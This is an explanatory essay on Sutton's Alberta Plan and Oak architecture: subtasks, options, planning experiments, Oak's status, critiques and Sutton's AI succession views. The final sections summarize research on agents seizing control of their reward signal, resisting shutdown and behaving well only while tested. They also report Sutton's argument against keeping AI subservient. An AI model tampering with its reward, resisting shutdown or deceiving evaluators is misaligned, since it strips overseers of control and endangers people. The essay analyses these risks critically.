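The first term is the ordinary estimate of the state's value. In the second, $x_i$ is the feature, $w_i$ is its present weight in that estimate, and $\bar{w}^i$ is one of the highest weights it has had. The second term is a bonus that treats the feature as if it were at its most valuable. The subtask is only useful if the weight varies. Being in the kitchen is worth more when there is food there, so an agent benefits from learning how to get there before it needs to. If the weight never changed, the agent could learn it once and planning would add nothing.

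In an invented example, an agent can reach a door by two routes, one taking three steps at a reward of −5 each and the other taking four steps at −1 each. The door has an ordinary value of 0, and the subtask adds a bonus of 10 for stopping there. A subtask that counts only reaching the door quickly leads the agent along the three-step route, for a total of −15 + 10 = −5. A reward-respecting subtask also counts the rewards along the way, so it leads the agent along the four-step route, for a total of −4 + 10 = 6.

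Solving the subtask gives the agent an option, here a policy for walking the four-step route and a rule for stopping at the door. In general, an option stops as soon as stopping is worth at least as much as carrying on. The agent learns options off-policy, so it can work on several while doing something else.

The agent then learns a model of the option. In the example, the model predicts a reward of −4 and a final position at the door. It leaves out the bonus of 10, which served only to shape the option and which the agent never receives.

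To plan, the agent applies the same kind of update as before, with options alongside single actions. It adds the predicted −4 to the door's current value. While that value is 0, going to the door comes to −4, and the agent does better to stay put if staying costs nothing. Now suppose the agent learns that there is food at the door, which raises the door's value to 12. One planning update gives −4 + 12 = 8, and going to the door immediately becomes the better choice. An option for the quick route would give −15 + 12 = −3, so the agent would still not use it. (These sums leave out the average reward, which the full method would subtract for every step the option takes.)

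Sutton, Machado and colleagues first tried this in a simulated grid of 72 cells, divided into two rooms joined by a single hallway. The agent earned +1 for reaching a goal in the far room and −1 for each step through a patch of bad ground on the direct route to the hallway. After wandering at random for 50,000 steps, it had learned models of its four basic moves and of an option for reaching the hallway. The reward-respecting option went around the bad ground, and planning with it was much faster than planning with the basic moves alone. An option that took the shortest path made planning slower than having no option, perhaps because the agent had to consider it at every update although it was rarely part of a good route.

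The advantage remained when the researchers made the bonus weight ten times larger. At a hundred times the original weight, the bonus outweighed the penalties, so the option took the agent straight through the bad ground and the advantage disappeared.

A larger test used four rooms, and each move went in an unintended direction a third of the time. The agent learned one option for each of four hallways. Planning with these options was faster than planning with shortest-path options or with two established alternatives, eigenoptions and option-critic. Eigenoptions come from the layout of the environment and ignore the main reward, while option-critic learns options from the main reward without setting subtasks. Planning with only basic moves started slowly but finished slightly ahead of everything else. That lead may mean little, since the scores were the planner's own estimates and some exceeded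 the highest possible value. In a world this small, options could speed up planning but could do little to improve the final plan.

The comparison may have put option-critic at a disadvantage. Its options were good only in the states it usually visited, but the planner chose which states to update at random. Sutton, Machado and colleagues suggest that option-critic might have done better with better search control, the problem Step 9 is meant to solve.

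These experiments provide good evidence about which kind of subtask helps planning, but little about whether an agent can find worthwhile subtasks for itself, because the researchers chose the hallways. The researchers also ran the four stages one after another instead of all at once, and gave every cell its own feature, so the agent never had to generalize from one place to another.

### Step 11: Oak

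Oak adds a way for the agent to correct its choice of concepts. The agent continually scores its features, subtasks, options and models by how useful they are, and replaces the worst. If an option's model never helps in planning, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and tries a feature it has not yet used. It also re-ranks its features as it finds out more about how useful they are for learning and planning.

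Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, puts feature construction at the start of the progression and calls the result FC-STOMP. The agent builds new features from those that have proved useful, then uses the new features to create further subtasks. A robot might begin with a feature for touching a handle and learn to grasp handles. It might then form a feature for an open door and eventually plan in terms of moving between rooms. Sutton believes that only computing power limits how abstract the concepts can become. According to The Tech, he illustrated the idea at MIT in May 2026 with a video of a baby moving from toy to toy. He suggested that the baby was setting itself problems, such as getting a toy to make its sound again.

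Step 11 also introduces an "option keyboard", which lets the agent combine options. Each key stands for one subtask, and the agent can press several keys at once, with different strengths, like a chord on a piano. Twenty on/off keys allow about a million combinations. Sutton and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, the agent learns an option for each key separately, and a chord blends their behaviour in fixed proportions. This is simple, but if one option would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the blend may run straight into it. In the second, a chord defines a new subtask, in which the agent earns the usual rewards and a final bonus for all the chosen features together. Learning to achieve each combination takes more learning overall but can avoid such conflicts. In both designs, the model learns what each chord leads to and uses the chord itself only as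 a name.

### Step 12: intelligence amplification

Sutton and colleagues propose two versions of this last step, both named after parts of the brain. Each would assist a partner, which could be a person, another program or another part of the same agent. The exo-cerebellum relies mainly on prediction and feature construction, and leaves decisions to the partner. For example, a prosthetic arm could predict which movement its wearer will want next and prepare for it. The exo-cortex would also form policies and plan, so it could do part of the partner's thinking. Sutton and colleagues hope it will multiply the partner's intelligence.

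The Alberta Plan cites a 2022 study by Pilarski and others as an early example of the exo-cerebellum. In that study, one agent learned predictions and used them to send signals to a second agent, which made the decisions. The plan gives no comparable example for the exo-cortex, and it describes its last steps as the least concrete and likely to change. Step 12 requires only an agent of the kind built in Step 10, so work on it can begin before Oak is finished.

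### How much of Oak exists

At the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton, Sutton divided Oak into eight processes that should all run at once:

1. learn a policy and value function for the main reward;
2. generate new features from existing ones;
3. rank the features;
4. set a subtask for each highly ranked feature;
5. learn options that solve the subtasks;
6. learn models of the options and actions;
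7. plan with the models;
8. keep track of how useful everything is, and keep or discard it accordingly.

He sorted the processes into four groups. Some seemed done, and others would be done if researchers could make deep networks learn continually and learn how to learn. For a third group, there were many ideas but no specific proposal. The last group seemed easy but had to wait for the rest. In May 2026, he still couldn't show large-scale examples because reliable continual learning was lacking. The Tech listed generating new features from existing ones as another unsolved problem. This gap is serious because every subtask, option and model in Oak starts from a feature.

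Nobody appears to have published a complete Oak agent, but related systems do some of what one would need to do. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) points out that most methods for discovering options aim at goals that specify every aspect of a state. Each option then works only in a narrow region, and the agent ends up with too many of them. The paper's algorithm bases each goal on a small set of relevant features, and it explored quickly in three image-based environments where rewards are rare, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. This supports Oak's approach of basing subtasks on features, although the paper tested the algorithm as an aid to exploration and Oak needs options that help with planning.

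*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) tests agents on a sequence of six tasks as they continually update a model and plan with it. All the agents learned each new task well, but an agent that simply kept training its model failed at the old task as soon as the next one began. Replaying stored experience helped, but less so as older experience became a smaller share of the total. Forgetting is therefore as much a problem for models as for the networks described earlier.

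Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nothing in the field learns a model and then plans with it, though he half expected a counterexample even as he said it. Several agents, including MuZero, contradict this. MuZero learned to predict the rewards, values and promising moves that would follow from its actions. By searching with these predictions, it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without the rules that AlphaZero used in its search. The Dreamer systems of Danijar Hafner and colleagues learn a compressed model of their surroundings and train a policy on imagined sequences. The third version learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer does not search before each move, but improving a policy with imagined experience is planning as the Alberta Plan defines it. Sutton's gridworld agent also learned models and then planned with them.

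Javed's narrower claim is that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself. He had in mind models that predict only the next second or millisecond, and MuZero and Dreamer do predict one step at a time. But agents can already discover options, which deep learning researchers usually call skills. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes methods that find skills online by favouring those that lead to distinct behaviour, and others that extract skills from recorded demonstrations. In DADS, a 2019 method by Archit Sharma and colleagues, simulated robots discovered their own skills, learned to predict the effects of each, and then planned with them. The model still predicted one step at a time, and the robots discovered their skills in a separate phase before planning, but DADS makes Javed's claim hard to defend as stated. No agent yet seems to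 keep creating and replacing its abstractions while it plans with them, which is the harder part of what Oak promises.

### Does Oak build in too much?

After Sutton's 2025 talk, the reinforcement learning researcher Jake Beck said on the podcast TalkRL that he found it odd that Sutton had warned against building in structure and then presented an architecture full of it. Beck argued that a network with memory, trained on enough tasks, can learn to plan and even learn how to learn. He pointed to LLMs, which can pick up a new task from examples in their context. Alex Goldie added that most breakthroughs in the past decade of deep learning came from using less structure and more data. He thought designers should make sure a network can plan, then let planning emerge if it is useful.

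Another participant, Cornelius Braun, was more sympathetic and recalled Sutton's answer that he has no problem with researchers building in assumptions but thinks they should not be proud of it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the bitter lesson allows for "fancy algorithms" as long as they scale with computation. Oak contains a procedure for forming concepts but no facts about any particular world, and Sutton imagines the core of such an agent could fit into about five pages of code.

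This means Sutton is not being inconsistent, but it does not answer the practical objection. He could be as wrong about how an agent should form abstractions as the designers of edge detectors were about vision. Beck and Goldie can point to powerful systems that acquired their abilities largely by training, while the STOMP progression has been shown to work only in small grids. But those systems do not learn continually in the way Sutton wants, so their success does not show that an agent could learn that way without Oak's structure.

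Beck also saw a conflict between two of Sutton's aims. Sutton wants agents to learn while they operate and also to learn how to learn, but the second seems to need a long training phase beforehand. Javed's answer, in effect, is to do both at once. He told Sequoia Capital that earlier researchers had explored learning to learn on prepared collections of problems, and that he and Sutton want it to work from a single stream of experience. If they succeed, the conflict disappears, but so far they have shown it working mainly on the simple problems of Step 1.

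### Who has pursued the plan

Alphabet closed DeepMind's Edmonton office in January 2023, five months after the plan appeared, during mass layoffs. That June, Sutton announced Openmind Research, a non-profit that would pursue the plan and make its research open-source (Golob, 2023, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*). He also partnered with Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by the video-game programmer John Carmack.

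In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen to found Oak Lab in Toronto. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* compares to the power a human brain uses.

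The founders have in mind a network with a trillion parameters, or learned numbers. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible today because just keeping a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that computers double in efficiency every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold improvement in ten years. At that rate, an agent would need to run on 2,000 watts now to run on 20 watts in ten years. To reach 20 watts in five years, it would need to run on 200 watts now, because efficiency would improve only tenfold.

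Javed believes the right algorithms could already do better than 2,000 watts, but neither he nor Sutton has demonstrated it. He expects results to get worse before they get better, and thinks the largest AI companies are too committed to their products to accept that. Oak Lab plans to start with a handful of people who have worked on these ideas for years, and to grow slowly.

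## How does the plan relate to Sutton's view that AI will succeed humanity?

Sutton believes that power will eventually pass from present-day humans to AI, or to humans whom AI has enhanced. He calls this succession and argues for it on his own; the Alberta Plan, which he wrote with Bowling and Pilarski, doesn't mention it. In a short passage on consequences, the three predict that understanding intelligence will profoundly affect the economy, society and individual lives. They admit that the effects are hard to foresee and that people can abuse any powerful technology, but they are convinced that "more far-sighted and complex intelligence will overall be good for the world". They offer no argument for this and do not propose that anyone hand power to AI.

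None of the Alberta Plan's twelve steps prepares for AI to succeed humanity. Some online accounts mistakenly describe it as a plan for transferring power to AI, and link it to *AI succession*, a talk Sutton gave at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2023, the year after he published the plan. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes him telling the audience that they should not resist succession but "embrace it and prepare for it". He also asked why anyone would want to keep more intelligent beings "subservient to us".

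### How Sutton's position developed

Sutton held much of this view well before the plan. His slides *Creating Human-level AI*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, are undated but include a chart that runs to 2014. In them, he described sharing power with AI as "the hard problem". He warned that superintelligent slaves, meaning AIs made to work for others against their will, would become superintelligent adversaries. He wanted people to set up social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms that would let people and AIs compete and cooperate peacefully. He said that "conventional humans" would inevitably become less important, and advised them to lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their "circle of empathy".

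In April 2022, four months before the plan appeared, Sutton urged researchers in Alberta to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) quotes him comparing this achievement to the rise of human life on Earth.

At a University of Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton questioned whether AI should always share human goals. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and suggested that people might treat some AIs as citizens rather than tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who spoke with him, said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is poor reassurance, since humans have wiped out many species,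 including the great auk.

By 2025 Sutton was presenting succession as a stage in the history of the universe. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) records his first large public talk after the Turing Award, and he explained "the Age of Design" to Patel that September. In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, and planets to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People are now starting to design intelligent things, which will be able to design others in turn. Sutton argued that because designers understand what they make, they can change it in new ways and at different speeds.

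The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports on a keynote he gave in Shanghai the same month. He said that organizations and people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, and he recommended "decentralized cooperation" instead of a common purpose. Sutton (2026) made the political point more sharply in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a February talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he wrote that with AI as with people, "we should avoid centralized control based on fear/safety".

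Later in 2026, an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked Sutton whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab achieved all its goals. "I don't think that's true at all," he replied, predicting a more exciting and interesting world for humans. This is compatible with his older view that humans will become less important. He did not say how much power they would keep.

### Is succession inevitable?

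Sutton gave Patel his argument in four parts:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

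Sutton concluded that succession to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans" was more or less inevitable, and called the four premises "clear and sure to happen". He had been less certain in the earlier slides, where he said human-level AI was not inevitable because people might destroy themselves first. He put the chance of human-level AI at 90%.

The first premise is true, but it does not show that nobody can stop or restrict AI. Governments that agree on little else have banned chemical weapons. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that superintelligence is "far from inevitable" and that people should refuse to build it, while still developing AI as a tool. In December 2026, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had set out five things AI legislation should include and described steps his company had already taken on its own. A proposal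 and one company's restraint fall far short of an enforceable agreement. Sutton also gave a good reason in his slides to doubt that such an agreement would hold: AI is worth too much to too many independent actors. This makes succession more likely, but not certain.

Sutton has a reasonable case for the next two premises. He argued in the slides that if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually work out how they function, and can then improve on them with materials and technology that evolution never had. The argument may not need the second premise, because a company could train a superintelligence without understanding how it works.

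The fourth premise is the weakest. The most intelligent people do not usually run countries, and wealth, law, weapons and loyalty all affect who does. The premise fits humans and other animals better, where the gap in intelligence is much larger. AI also would not need to seize power by force. A comment on *Alignment and succession*, an essay about successionist ideas, points out that humans could gradually lose power without anyone violating their property rights. For example, companies might hand more and more decisions to AI because those that refused lost money. Laws could slow or prevent this, so the fourth premise depends partly on the first.

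Sutton's conclusion also covers very different futures. People who use AI to think better might remain recognizably human and keep control of their societies, or independent AIs might replace them. Even if Sutton showed that one of these must happen, we would not know which.

The Alberta Plan relates to the second premise of Sutton's argument because it aims to find out how intelligence works. Its last step, in which an agent amplifies a partner's intelligence, could also lead to the augmented humans in his conclusion. But the plan and the prediction do not depend on each other. Patel accepts all four premises and the conclusion, yet expects LLMs, rather than agents built on the plan, to reach human-level intelligence first. Someone else could build assistants with the plan's methods while supporting strict laws to keep them under human control.

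### Should people welcome it?

Someone can believe that succession is inevitable without welcoming it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived. Teslo objects to people around her treating the question as settled.

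Sutton goes further and encourages people to be proud. He told Patel that humans have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, and that succeeding would be a triumph for science and the humanities. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified by them. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

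Patel replied that kinship would not be enough, because the Nazis were human and nobody should feel comfortable about handing them power. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls nation states or atom bombs, and that attitudes to succession depend on how people feel about change. Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what would replace him.

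Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to it because they were here first. He thought they should concentrate on their own lives and families. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop in a particular way, and said this would lead to conflict among people who want different futures. His argument applies at least as much to the people who build superintelligence, because if they succeed, they will change the future for everybody, including those who never wanted it.

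Patel then compared AI to children, saying that parents need not plan their children's careers but do try to give them good values. When Sutton asked whether there are values that everyone can agree on, Patel suggested honesty and a willingness to refuse harmful requests, which people can agree on without agreeing on all of morality. Sutton accepted that teaching general principles might make good outcomes more likely. He added that it was very important that change be voluntary rather than "imposed on people".

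That is his most valuable concession, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. People can choose whether to use an AI system that enhances their own thinking, but if AI will gain power regardless of what they want, they can't choose to live in a world where it hasn't. Sutton would need to explain how people could refuse succession, or accept that for many of them it would not be voluntary.

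Sutton's political alternative, decentralized cooperation, has a similar weakness. People with different goals often cooperate because they need one another and because no individual can overpower all the rest. Sutton acknowledges in his slides that relations with AI would involve greater "asymmetries". A superintelligence might need nothing that humans could offer. Rules that protect the weaker side would help, and he has called for legal and political mechanisms, but someone has to be able to enforce them. His warning against putting all AI under one authority, which could abuse its power, is more convincing. However, safety rules do not require a single authority, and he accepts limits on self-driving cars.

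The appeal to cosmic history does not settle whether succession is good either. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that evolution does not work for the good of a species and has often produced bad results for humans. Competition among AIs could leave them in perpetual conflict, which would be bad for them as well. Sutton might reply that designed AIs will escape this because they will not be replicators. But he also expects people to copy AIs, which he told Patel would be a huge saving, and he expects the copies to learn different things. Natural selection could still favour the copies that are best at spreading.

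*Why I am not a successionist* makes a simpler objection. Its author prefers humans for the same reason he prefers his own family, and would not let smarter, kinder or happier strangers replace his relatives. Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see AI as kin, though he admitted to Patel that they hold their views about it so strongly that it hardly seems like a choice. Although the author's preference does not prove that humans matter more than AIs, it gives people a reason to resist their own replacement, and Sutton's charge of entitlement does not remove that reason.

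Each side has also tried to explain why the other holds its view. Sutton says some people benefit from fear of AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea of succession spreads because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and seeing replacement by AI as heroic or inevitable is easier. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither shows whether the fears are justified.

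Torres (2026) criticizes the label "AI successionism" in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. Torres cites a definition from the news site Vox, in which successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world "even if that means we go extinct". Torres objects that many people who reject this position still want posthumans to replace the biological species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Sutton's version of succession includes both AI successors and transformed humans. He shares the cosmic outlook of the successionists Vox describes and their opposition to keeping AI subservient, but his talk of sharing power does not fit a willingness to let humans die out.

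### Would the agent take control of its own reward?

Another objection concerns the plan's design and doesn't depend on Sutton's views about succession. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have an incentive to take over whatever process supplies its reward.

Suppose a household robot earns a reward when its owner presses a button after it has tidied a room. So far, a tidy room and a pressed button have always occurred together, so the robot can't tell from experience which one produces the reward. A capable robot could find out by pressing the button in an untidy room. The reward would arrive, and from then on the best policy would be to keep pressing the button and stop the owner from taking it away. Scolding the robot would not help unless it affected the reward.

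Even after the robot controls the button, more energy and equipment would always make that control a little more secure. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, which summarizes the paper, says that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave them none for growing food. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that people would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. This conclusion assumes, among other things, that the agent can form hypotheses at least as well as a person and can outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it.

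The Alberta Plan is unusually vulnerable to this argument because an agent that took control of its reward signal would fit the description of the agents Sutton and colleagues want to build. They define reward as the agent's ultimate goal, and they want agents that learn to "predict and control their sensory input signals", above all reward.

The plan's commitments also rule out some remedies. Cohen and colleagues discuss five, and have concerns about all of them. One is myopia, which means having the agent maximize only near-term reward, but the plan's agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited life. Another is imitation learning, in which the agent copies people, but the plan gives low priority to human examples. The others are risk aversion, quantilization (choosing at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best) and inverse reinforcement learning, in which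 the agent infers what people want from their behavior. These three would be easier to combine with continual learning, but they would change the simple goal the plan is based on.

Some critics doubt that reward would become the agent's goal. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it, because it would change what he cares about. An agent trained by reward might similarly come to value tidy rooms and have no wish to press the button. This objection is serious for systems that merely acquire habits from reward, but weaker for the plan's agent, which uses a model to predict reward and then changes its policy to get more. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses diagrams of cause and effect to study when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward, so a careful designer may be able to remove some of the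 incentive. The agents researchers have built on the plan so far move around small grids and are far too simple to pose the danger.

Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, gave a broader warning at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, two years after Sutton's talk there. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, report that he said AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. On this view, an agent might resist people because they could switch it off before it achieved its goals, even if it never tampered with its reward.

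### Can anyone test an agent that keeps changing?

Developers normally test an AI system before they release it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that this will not work for sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. Such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and testing is unlikely to reveal this because an agent that realizes it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. The paper proposes that governments forbid developers to build these agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author, had chaired Sutton's discussion in Toronto the year before.

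Continual learning also makes an agent harder to test, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. When the weights of an LLM stay fixed, developers can at least test the same network that people will use. Under the Alberta Plan's rule of temporal uniformity, an agent never stops learning, so its network keeps changing after it passes a test. In Oak, the agent's subtasks and concepts change too. Thousands of copies in different places would each change differently.

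Developers could test the agents repeatedly, limit what they can do, and save earlier versions to restore. They could also use continual learning to correct bad behaviour that a fixed system would keep repeating. But these measures all require people to keep some control over the agents after release, which becomes harder to reconcile with Sutton's hopes for AI autonomy as the agents grow more capable.

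Sutton has recognized a related problem. He told Sequoia Capital that his biggest ambition was a mind that could keep learning and remain coherent "rather than drifting off into crazy land". He also warned Patel that an AI which absorbed knowledge from its copies might take in viruses or hidden goals that could "warp" it. Both concerns are about whether the agent can keep its own mind in order. A coherent agent could still pursue a goal that harms people, or find that the easiest way to achieve its goal is to take control of its reward.

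Sutton's argument about slavery comes closer to an answer. If attempts to control AI turn it into an adversary, control may itself be dangerous. But by his definition, a slave works against its will, and he also says that the designer can choose any reward. An agent that really found helping people rewarding would not be a slave. If Cohen and colleagues are right, however, a designer can reward an agent whenever it helps and still end up with one that cares only about the reward.
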